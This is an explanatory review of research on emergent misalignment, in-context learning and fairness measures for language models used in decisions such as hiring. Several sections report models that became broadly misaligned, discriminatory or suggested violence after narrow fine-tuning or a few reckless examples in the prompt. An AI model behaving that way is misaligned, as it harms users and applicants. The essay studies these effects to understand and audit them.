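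Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers whoever they were playing. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 19% of the time before training, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. It also contradicted itself more when it answered the same question again as the same person. So the training seems to damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as changing which character the assistant plays, and secure code does some of this damage too.

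It is also unclear which kinds of text have the effect. If the bad characters come from web pages, training on more of those pages should bring them out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated misaligned features in three open models. They found stories about villains, accounts of coercive control and much sarcastic opinion writing. They gave each document a suitable prompt, cleaned it up and trained the models on the results. At most 4.6% of a model's answers became misaligned, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these raised the misaligned share to as much as 10.4%, with far less incoherence.

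Questions and answers inspired by random documents also had some effect, up to about 4% in the same model, so part of this came from the format or the machine-written style and the rest came from the villains. Vetter and colleagues suggest that synthetic examples, unlike a web page about a villain, may attach an existing character to the assistant's role.

They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had reported doing so two months earlier in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets produced broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers produced more.

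This suggests that human writing can have the effect if it actually consists of answers to questions. But the harm from good chemistry answers is odd, because a villain is unlikely to write the best answer on a chemistry forum. Some of the harm probably came from the model forgetting earlier alignment training, as classifier researchers would have predicted. OpenAI's results with human data were also weak and mixed. GPT-4o became misaligned only when it was also becoming slightly incoherent, or when the starting model was already slightly misaligned.

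### Is the spread just ordinary generalization?

In emergent misalignment, training a model on insecure code can change what it says about robbing banks, though the two seem unrelated. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the two are related in the model's representations, and that one can predict where the misalignment will spread before training.

They took six models and four bad datasets, in 12 combinations, and collected 822 real user questions that someone could answer in an evil way. For each question they recorded the original model's activations, written here as a, and compared them with c, the average activations for the prompts in the bad dataset. The distance between them is

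1 − cos(a, c),

which is 0 when a and c point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Only then did they train the models and have another model rate how evil the answers were. The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect match. Before the training it was −0.07.

The correlation looks stronger than it would for individual questions because the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-fitting layer of each model, though many other layers also showed the pattern. Openness could also explain some of the pattern in the three datasets of bad advice, because open-ended questions leave more room for an evil answer and were also the closest to the training data. For insecure code, openness and closeness to the training data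 were not strongly related, so that case is more convincing.

Li and colleagues then tested the rival explanations by rewriting bad medical advice as code, keeping the content, and doing the reverse with the insecure code. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average, presumably because the test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly concludes that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts that share the training data's task than to those that share its subject.

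Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that all bad datasets strengthen a single "misalignment direction". In the Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. Nadaf had found that three misaligned models changed in nearly the same direction, but Li and colleagues would expect this result because all three models had learned from bad advice.

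Their last argument compares a fine-tuned model with one that has been told to be evil. If fine-tuning switched on an evil persona, the two should behave alike. Across four models, the average correlation with distance was −0.08 under the evil instruction and −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in one, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in another. They have therefore shown a consistent pattern for fine-tuning but not for instructions.

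I find it hard to see the two accounts as true rivals.

Distance from the training data predicts which questions the training will affect, but not how the model will answer them. A persona could explain why the answers to nearby questions are criminal instead of merely wrong. Distance also doesn't easily explain the security-class result. Both versions of that dataset consist of requests for code, so they should lie at similar distances from a question about quick cash, yet only one made GPT-4o suggest violence. The evidence for distance is also a correlation, whereas Nadaf changed the outcome by intervening on the model. The simplest reading is that bad data strengthens a character the model had already learned, which then appears mostly in situations that resemble the training.

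### Training a model against its own beliefs

Most of the datasets so far contained harmful advice, which few developers would train on deliberately. In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues asked whether training on harmless falsehoods is enough to change a model's behaviour more broadly. They define a model's belief as something measurable, such as how much more probability the model gives to the true answer than to a false one in a multiple-choice question.

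Researchers collected wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and trained a copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each level. Models trained on worse answers became more misaligned on unrelated questions. For models trained on arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability. After training, the models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still assigned higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

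Very wrong answers differ from mildly wrong ones in other ways, so the researchers also varied belief while holding the falsehood fixed. They took 12 facts that the model firmly believed and trained it on the opposite of each, using two kinds of dataset. One was written by a model told to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences. The second kind of training changed the model's belief more and misaligned it less for 11 of the 12 facts. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because the two datasets also differ in wording. Text from a model told to keep up a pretence may read as if a liar wrote it, in which case the persona account would predict the same result.

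In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, training on subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than training on obviously wrong advice did. The grading may explain this difference, because obviously wrong training data led to more absurd or satirical answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Given these results, the rule that a model copies its labels, mistakes included, may be incomplete. A model trained on labels it has good reason to reject may also learn something about the kind of assistant that would give them. In many cases, ordinary labelling errors are probably too rare to have this second effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers or three-quarters of the code examples were bad.

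### Does social bias spread this way?

There is little direct evidence about bias. Research on emergent misalignment grew out of AI safety, and its standard questions are mostly about crime, power and dangerous advice. OpenAI's 44 prompts fall into eight categories, none of which is discrimination. Weckauff and colleagues' 350 questions include some on stereotypes and discrimination, but their main results combine these with the other questions.

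One of the standard questions is what the model really thinks about women and men, and *Alignment Pretraining* includes an answer to it from a model trained on risky financial advice among its examples of misaligned answers. Of the features that Vetter and colleagues tested in Gemma 2, the one that caused the most misalignment when strengthened concerned rules about how men and women ought to behave. At full effect, 35% of the model's answers were misaligned. So a misaligned model can probably express sexism, but we can't tell from either example how often narrow training makes a model sexist.

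Domingues and colleagues built a better benchmark for testing whether narrow training changes only narrow behaviour. It scores discrimination separately from seven other behaviours, leaves out questions on the subject of the training data, and compares each model with a copy trained on good answers to the same prompts. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so the overall rate is a poor guide to discrimination.

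The clearest case of a social bias arising from unrelated training involves data with nothing wrong in it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small open models on 1,000 questions and answers about subjects like animal breeding, where it is normal to select by sex. They then asked the models about people, for instance in the workplace. On questions of gender equality, between 0.6% and 3.4% of the models' answers were misaligned before this training, and between 29% and 51% were afterwards.

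The models did about as well as before on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, and their answers about privacy and physical safety mostly changed little. They seem to have learned to choose by sex, and to have applied this wherever a question looked similar. The models represented the questions about animals and the questions about people very similarly, and when the researchers reduced this similarity during training, the effect usually shrank. These results fit Li and colleagues' account much better than the persona account, because an example in which a farmer picks cows for milking is no evidence that its author is sexist.

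The size of the effect is partly due to the design, since the researchers wrote each test question to match a training example. They therefore tried a milder version with 391 examples from Dolly, a public dataset for instruction tuning. These examples ask for a choice among options, such as which vehicles to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Training on them made models worse at questions about which group of job applicants to avoid, and more so than training on 391 random examples from the same dataset. An employer could easily have data like this. Screening training data one example at a time can miss such effects, because each example may be acceptable on its own.

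In a parallel experiment on privacy, general safety examples did not reliably prevent the problem, but 50 good examples from the affected area did. As with the classifiers that inherited a bias from pretraining, the remedy was data that directly contradicted the unwanted lesson, though it is difficult to know which area needs such data.

Training a model to avoid one kind of bias can also affect others. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three open models to avoid gender bias, using questions such as which of two preschool teachers is the good one. When the question gives no relevant information, the right answer is "can't tell". Overall, the models improved on most kinds of bias, including kinds they had not been trained on. But on questions without enough information, all three became significantly worse about physical appearance, and performance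 also declined on sexual orientation and disability. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also reports that reducing one kind of bias can raise or lower others, with the largest improvements and the largest setbacks both in religious bias.

Different kinds of bias must therefore rely on some of the same parts of the model. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) offer more evidence of this. They located neurons that help a model recognize one kind of bias, and found that strengthening them also reduced other kinds. They strengthened the neurons while the model was running, without training it, so the result shows only that a connection exists through which training might spread a bias.

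We can't tell from this what would happen if an employer fine-tuned a model on ten years of prejudiced hiring decisions. If the recruiters marked down women, the model might learn only to do the same. Like the models trained on animal breeding, it might extend the habit to situations that look similar, such as promotions. Or it might infer that a generally prejudiced recruiter made the decisions, and start marking down older or disabled applicants too. The training could even affect the model's beliefs, since the model may recognize that a rejected woman was well qualified and have to learn to say otherwise.

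Researchers could test this with a version of the security-class experiment. They would train two copies of a model on the same prejudiced decisions. One copy's prompts would present the decisions as real recommendations, while the other's would present them as examples of discrimination for a course on employment law. The researchers would then test both copies on groups that don't appear in the training data.

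## Is behaviour fixed once training ends?

An auditor can test a trained classifier once and rely on the result until somebody retrains it. A language model is also a fixed function once training ends, but its input is the whole prompt. If x is an applicant's record, a classifier computes f(x), while a language model computes p(y | c, x), the probability of an output y given the record and c, the rest of the prompt. The rest of the prompt may include a system message, a job advertisement, a description of the company and a list of past decisions.

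The fifth rule therefore holds for the function but not for the answer an applicant gets, because an employer can change c in an afternoon and the same record can then get a different answer. An employer with ten years of prejudiced hiring decisions might pass the prejudice on to a model just by pasting some of those decisions into the prompt, without fine-tuning.

### How a model learns from its prompt

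Suppose a prompt lists twelve sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. Compliments are labelled "foo" and complaints "bar". After a thirteenth sentence, another complaint, a base model will tend to write "bar". It can't have learned this label in pretraining, because "bar" doesn't ordinarily mean a complaint.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three small models do this. Much of the work falls to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the process goes roughly like this:

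1. At each label, about twenty heads in the middle layers record what kind of sentence came before it.
2. At the end of the new sentence, the model works out what kind of sentence that is.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers look back for labels with a matching record and copy them.
4. About two dozen other heads push against whichever label came last, which stops the model from simply repeating it.

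The researchers checked these steps by moving internal activations between two prompts that differed in one sentence or label. The examples work like a small lookup table that exists only while the model reads the prompt, so the table disappears if the employer deletes the examples.

### The dispute over labels in the prompt

If the labels are invented words, a model has to rely on the examples. With ordinary labels such as "positive" and "negative", it could ignore the examples and use what it already knows. For some years researchers disagreed about whether models rely on the examples or on what they already know.

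Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 labelled examples, then replaced every label with a random one from the possible answers. A classifier trained on such data would learn nothing, because the labels would be unrelated to the inputs. The language models typically lost only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes often lowered performance more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated ones lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the comparisons, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mostly show what kind of text to expect and which answers are available, and that the model can already do the task.

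But a random label in a two-way task is right half the time, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when the examples consistently contradict what the model learned in training. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested that by flipping every label, so that favourable film reviews were marked "negative". It left the test answers unchanged, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. One large model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores hardly changed, and the GPT-3 models fell to about chance but no further. Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow the flipped labels. The base model PaLM got as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version never fell clearly below chance.

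All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The paper's main evidence is that the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model.

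The paper also reports that Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of short film reviews correctly when given eight correctly labelled examples. With eight examples whose labels were flipped, it got 47.4% right, which is about chance. Eight flipped examples were enough to cancel what the model knew about the words but not to reverse it. Accuracy was still falling as the researcher added examples, so a longer prompt might have gone further.

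Gao and Gao measured the balance more finely in four sizes of the Qwen3 base model. They ran each prompt once with ordinary word labels and once with the two words swapped, and recorded the log odds of the answer that fit the examples. The examples and the words' meanings favour the same answer when the labels are ordinary and opposite answers when they are swapped. Half the sum of the two results therefore measures the effect of the examples, and half the difference measures the effect of the words' meanings.

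| Parameters | Pull of the examples | Pull of the words' meaning | Net pull towards the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Both pulls grow with size, but the pull of the examples grows faster. The largest model's net pull of 1.05 means odds of nearly three to one in favour of the flipped label. This is the trend Wei and colleagues found, within one family of recent models, and it looks like a gradual shift in the balance between the two pulls, not an ability that small models lack altogether.

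Both pulls were about two and a half times as strong (7.30 and 6.75) in the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model as in its base, so their ratio hardly changed. Alignment training had a similar effect on hiring decisions, where it mostly made models more decisive. All of these models are far smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026, which may follow contrary examples more readily, or may have learned to give them less weight.

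### How many examples does it take?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how behaviour changes as examples accumulate. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, for instance that the assistant in this conversation is a narcissist and that it is not. After N examples that all fit the first hypothesis, the log odds of the matching behaviour are

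b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log odds before any examples, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. If α were 0, each example would add the same amount, as in the calculation about insecure code. Bigelow and colleagues include this discount because earlier studies found that models' predictions improve with prompt length following a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly.

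If a behaviour has a prior probability of 1%, b is about −4.6. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1, the evidence from N examples is the square root of N. Sixteen examples therefore add 4, which brings the log odds to −0.6 and the probability to about 36%. Twenty-five examples add 5 and bring the probability to 60%, and 64 add 8 and bring it to 97%. The table adds two other prior probabilities.

| Probability with no examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 25 examples | 64 examples |
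|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 13% | 75% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 60% | 97% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 94% | 99.7% |

The change is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again. Most of it happens around the point where the evidence cancels the prior, at about 21 examples in the middle row.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues showed models up to 128 answers from a character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, then asked whether they would say various statements. They also steered the models by adding a direction that represented the character to their internal activations. In the formula, this steering adds a constant to the log odds. On data left out of the fitting, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the models' behaviour was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger than the others,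 took on the characters after only a few examples.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers estimated the formula's constants from the model's behaviour, averaged over many prompts, and the held-out data they tested it on came from the same characters at other steering strengths. The results show that the curve has the right shape, but they can't be used to predict how fast a model will pick up a new behaviour without measuring it first.

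The formula helps settle the dispute over labels. Under it, an example counts for a hypothesis if its label fits and against it otherwise. Random labels in a two-way task roughly cancel out, leaving the model with what it knew before. Flipped labels all count in the same direction, so their effect builds up. When the researchers also tried flipped labels on financial news, the model learned to use them, though it needed many more examples than it had needed to adopt a character. That fits badly with the claim that models of this size can't learn to use flipped labels at all.

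As with classifiers, wrong labels that agree with one another because of prejudice should also do more harm than scattered ones caused by carelessness. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that wrong labels in a prompt reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points more when they all gave the same wrong answer than when they gave several. Giving an example a wrong label also reduced accuracy by about 13 points more than deleting it, so an employer who doubts a past decision would do better to leave it out.

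An extreme case is a prompt whose examples all have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small base models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then described a dog. The models preferred "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had both labels. With seven "cat" labels out of eight, Qwen3 8B still got 42% of the dogs right, but with eight it got none. An employer who shows a model only the résumés of people who were hired, to convey what a good candidate looks like, may instead teach it to approve everyone. In at least one instruction-tuned model, using the normal chat format made the effect much weaker.

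Liu thinks a related result counts against Bayesian accounts. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu thinks a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. But it can learn what kind of answer to expect, since a ninth nonsense word is a reasonable guess after eight in a row.

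### Examples and the gap between men and women

*SMITE* (Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2025) tested how examples affect differences between groups, on a dataset that researchers had long used to study bias in classifiers. The data come from the 1994 American census, and the task is to predict from details such as age, job and education whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Four language models made predictions for 1,000 people. The table shows, for each model, the difference in percentage points between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than $50,000.

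| Examples in the prompt | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 34.0 |
| Chosen at random | 22.8 | 21.8 | 17.2 | 35.2 |
| Most similar people | 18.6 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 23.0 |
| Chosen for accuracy and a small gap | 15.0 | 14.8 | 13.3 | 20.2 |

Random examples nearly halved the gap for GPT-4o mini and made almost no difference for the other three. For the last row, the researchers tested sets of examples on similar people whose incomes they knew, and kept the set with the lowest sum of errors and difference between the sexes. This reduced the gap for all four models, and each was more accurate than without examples.

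The improvement depends partly on the measure used. Dividing one sex's rate by the other's, instead of subtracting, puts Llama's result 36% away from equality without examples and 40% away with the chosen ones. The gap in percentage points can shrink while the ratio gets worse if a model predicts high incomes for fewer people of both sexes.

Changing the labels of the examples can also narrow the gap. Chhikara and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which flipping them significantly reduced bias. However, eight flipped labels made Llama 3.1 8B classify film reviews roughly at random, and random classification treats men and women equally. Unless accuracy holds up, a smaller gap after flipping may only mean that the model has stopped using the records.

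The group make-up of the examples also matters. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, cite work in which prioritising examples from minority groups made language models' predictions fairer. Their own experiments used models built for tables of data, which also learn from examples without changing their weights. They compared several ways of preparing the examples, including taking equal numbers from each group. Fairness improved consistently, with little loss of accuracy, only when they chose people whose group a separate classifier could not confidently guess from the rest of their record. Such examples give a model little chance to connect the group with the outcome. Equal numbers alone don't prevent that connection, since a balanced set can still contain mostly successful men and unsuccessful women.

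Many companies would have software look up the past cases most similar to the new one and paste them into the prompt, rather than pick examples by hand. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on political texts, which models had to sort into categories such as kinds of protest or policy. Looking up similar examples made the models considerably more accurate on two of three datasets. But taking the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using a language model, gave 74% to 93% of the same improvement. When the researchers changed the labels on those examples but kept the texts, the models' answers moved towards the new labels.

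A résumé screener built this way would work much like an old-fashioned classifier that copies the decisions made about similar people. The first rule, that a model copies its labels, would then apply to the employer's past decisions, even though no one had trained a model on them.

### What written instructions can do

An employer can also tell the model not to discriminate, but in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests such an instruction was not enough to prevent discrimination once the prompt described a real company. The effect of an instruction depends on the rest of the prompt.

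Mishra and colleagues found that written definitions can also have surprisingly little effect on models' answers. They shuffled the definitions in the prompt, so that "rally" might have the definition of another kind of protest. For reports of American protests, Mistral 7B followed the supplied definition 11% of the time and the label's original meaning 56% of the time. For party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%. Fine-tuning on the task increased models' reliance on the original meanings in every case and mostly did not make them follow the supplied definitions any better. Relabelling the examples to match the new definitions did help.

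These were small models, and asking a model to use a shuffled definition is stranger than asking it to be fair. Still, the result suggests a weakness in a common kind of instruction. An employer might write that "qualified" means having certain skills, regardless of gaps in employment. If the model already associates the word with an unbroken career, or if everyone with a gap is rejected in the prompt's examples, the model may not follow the employer's definition. Stating the policy and including examples that follow it should work better than stating the policy alone.

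### Can bad examples change a model's character?

Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice can make a model misbehave in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a few bad examples in a prompt can do the same in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in the prompt, then asked the model unrelated questions. The same text appeared in one version as the assistant's own earlier answers and in the other as documents to consult.

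Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often with the first version than with the second, where fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. So bad examples can have broad effects without any training, but only in some models and only when the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue. Framing made a similar difference in the security-class experiment.

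The effect doesn't fully follow Bigelow and colleagues' formula. In Gemini, it was strongest with two to eight examples about money and weakened in longer prompts because the model refused more often. More examples give a model more evidence about the character it should play, but they may also make it more obvious that something is wrong.

Liu and colleagues took prompts that produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time and added a system message telling the model to treat the material as untrusted evidence. The model then gave no misaligned answers in any of the four tests. They did not try attacks designed to defeat the message. Their questions were mostly about values, money, health and physical risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples of prejudice against one group would lead the model to show prejudice against others.

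### What an audit can say without the prompt

An auditor who tests a model with a short prompt and no examples learns how it behaves without further context. In the formula, this test estimates b but not γ or α. It may not even estimate b well enough. A test of 100 cases has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and it could hardly distinguish that rate from 0.1%. With the numbers used above, 25 examples that encourage the behaviour would raise a 1% rate to 60% and a 0.1% rate to 13%.

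Such an audit can't reliably rank models either. In the income predictions, Mixtral had the smallest gap between men and women when the prompt contained no examples, and GPT-4o mini had one of the largest. With random examples, GPT-4o mini had the smallest gap. A company that chose Mixtral based on the first test would have chosen wrongly for a product whose prompts contain examples.

A test result that shows discrimination is more informative than one that shows equal treatment. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) argues that when examples in a prompt change what a model does, the model must already have had the capability, since its weights are the same. Similarly, one realistic prompt under which a model discriminates is enough to show that it can, though not how often users' prompts will bring that out. Equal treatment under one prompt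 is evidence only about prompts that are similar in the ways that matter, and nobody yet has a good list of those ways.

Auditors could learn more by testing a model on the same applicants with no examples, then with four, 16 and 64, some fair and some prejudiced, and plotting how its decisions change. This would show roughly how much biased material the model can take before its decisions change. No one has shown that the formula fits hiring decisions, but the measurements would be useful even if it doesn't.

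It makes sense to audit a particular employer's complete system, with its real system message, job advertisements and examples, and to repeat the audit when any of them changes. If the software looks up similar past cases for each applicant, there is no single prompt to test. Two versions of a résumé that differ only in the name may bring up different past cases, so the auditor has to send both through the whole system and let it build each prompt.

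## Do fairness measures and remedies built for classifiers still work?

An auditor who has run a set of applicants through an employer's whole system still has to decide whether the results are fair. In the classifier era, researchers usually judged fairness by comparing some rate across groups. They proposed many rates, most of them based on one of three ideas.

- Equal selection rates: the system says yes to the same share of each group. Researchers also call this demographic parity.
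- Equal error rates: the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people who get a yes, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people who get a no.
- Equal precision: among the people who get a yes, the same share of each group is qualified. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV).

Each measure addresses a different concern. Qualified applicants who are turned away have reason to care about false negatives. An employer may want equal precision, since otherwise the applicants selected from one group are less likely to be qualified than those selected from another. People who distrust the records of who is qualified may prefer to compare selection rates, which don't depend on those records.

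### Why the measures conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. Correct yeses then make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and mistaken ones make up (1 − p)FPR. A precision of PPV means that there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken yeses for every correct one. Setting the two expressions for the mistaken yeses equal and dividing by 1 − p gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied to software used in criminal courts:

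FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 50% are qualified in A and 20% in B. A screener has a precision of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in both groups. Its false-positive rate must then be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, in group B. The table shows what happens to group B if the employer equalizes a different measure instead.

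| Group | Selected | Precision | Qualified people missed | Unqualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| B, with A's precision and false-negative rate | 200 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| B, with both of A's error rates | 320 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| B, with A's selection rate | 500 | 40% at best | 0% at best | 37.5% at best |

The calculation is the same whether a recruiter, a coin toss or a language model makes the decisions, however capable the model is. Everyone is either qualified or not and gets either a yes or a no, so a group divides into four shares. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that these shares must add up to one, which leaves only three numbers free to vary. A group's base rate, precision and false-negative rate therefore determine its false-positive rate. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) extends the result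 from predictions to decisions in general.

Error rates and precision can all be equal across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the system makes no mistakes.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With those rates, a program that had the same precision and false-negative rate for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Unequal false-positive rates alone therefore don't prove that a program is prejudiced. But the reoffending rates may be misleading if they're based on arrests or convictions instead of crimes.

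Equalizing false-positive rates can also have perverse results. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that making predictions about Black defendants less accurate can lower their false-positive rate. Judges then detain some people by bad luck rather than because they are the riskiest. The rate also falls if more low-risk people come before the courts and go free, even though judges detain as many harmless people as before.

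Using different pass marks for different groups can equalize their error rates, but it can also widen the gap in precision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, and a given score means the same probability of being qualified in both. With a pass mark of 0.5 for everyone, precision is similar (73% and 69%), but the system misses 28% of the qualified people in the first group and 53% in the second. Lowering the second group's pass mark to 0.3 brings both of its error rates close to the first group's, but its precision drops to about 54%, as the identity requires. A person with a score of 0.4 is then accepted in the second group but rejected in the first.

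The conflict is mild when base rates are close. If they were 50% and 45% in the hiring example, the false-positive rates would be 20% and 16%, a gap many people would accept. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) finds that models can more easily satisfy the measures approximately when base rates are similar or predictions are precise, and that many useful models can do so.

### When a language model is the classifier

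This arithmetic also applies to language models, but they might produce smaller gaps between groups than ordinary classifiers do. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on six tasks, each pairing a dataset on income, reoffending or credit card default with sex, race or age.

The study applied eight older remedies to four ordinary kinds of classifier. Some of the remedies clean the training data, for instance by removing the part of each feature associated with sex or race. Others change the training objective or adjust some decisions afterwards, such as those close to the cutoff. For the language model, GPT-4o-mini, the study tried eight ways of choosing or relabelling 16 examples in the prompt.

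The older remedies did much better than the prompts. On average, the gap in selection rates was 48% smaller, and the gap in the share of qualified people who got a yes was 60% smaller. The average of the gaps in both error rates was 52% smaller. The ordinary classifiers were also about 11% more accurate.

One task, predicting whether defendants will reoffend, accounts for much of this lead. With no remedy, the rates at which GPT-4o-mini predicted that defendants would not reoffend differed by 61 percentage points between the two racial groups, compared with 29 points for ordinary classifiers. The remedies reduced these gaps to an average of 39 points for GPT-4o-mini and 12 for the classifiers. Without this task, the older remedies' advantage across the three measures falls to between 29% and 35%, which is still large.

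GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, though only on the income data. The older remedies left gaps 35% to 60% smaller than the average for these four models, depending on the measure and on whether the groups were sexes or races. DeepSeek, which came closest to the older remedies, had a gap of 8.3 points between high-earning men and women, slightly better than their 9.3, but it classified only 75% of people correctly, compared with 83% for the older remedies. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the strongest models of late 2026.

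The prompts contained only 16 examples, while the ordinary classifiers learned from thousands. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model on the whole training set, after cleaning it with one of three older remedies. The resulting gaps were 42% to 54% smaller than with prompting. The fine-tuned models were about as fair as the corrected classifiers, but not significantly fairer in any of 18 comparisons. Fine-tuning on the cleaned data gave gaps about 40% smaller than fine-tuning on the original data, so at least some of the old remedies still work when the model being trained is a language model.

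Earlier studies reported better results for prompts. Li and colleagues think this is because those studies used balanced test sets, with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of high and low earners. When Li's team tried the same prompts on balanced and natural samples, the gap in selection rates was 138% larger on the natural ones.

Balancing the sample gives both groups a base rate of 50%, which removes the main source of conflict between the measures. Suppose a model says yes to 80% of high earners and 10% of low earners, whatever their sex. In a balanced sample, it says yes to 45% of both men and women. In a sample where 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, it says yes to 31% of men and 17% of women, a gap in selection rates of 14 points. The model treats men and women with the same income alike in both samples.

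The measured gaps in error rates also grew, by 36% to 50%, but this is less convincing because each sample contained only 512 people. The natural samples had few high earners from the smaller racial group, so chance alone could produce large gaps. The racial gap in the share of high earners who got a yes averaged 8 points on balanced samples and 16 on natural ones, but it was only 7 points in the main experiment, which used a fifth of the whole dataset as its test set. Overall, balanced test sets made the language models look fairer, but mostly on selection rates.

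### Correcting a model that one can't retrain

Most employers who use a commercial model can't change its weights or look inside it, but they may be able to see the probabilities it gives to different answers. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) presents a three-step method that uses these probabilities.

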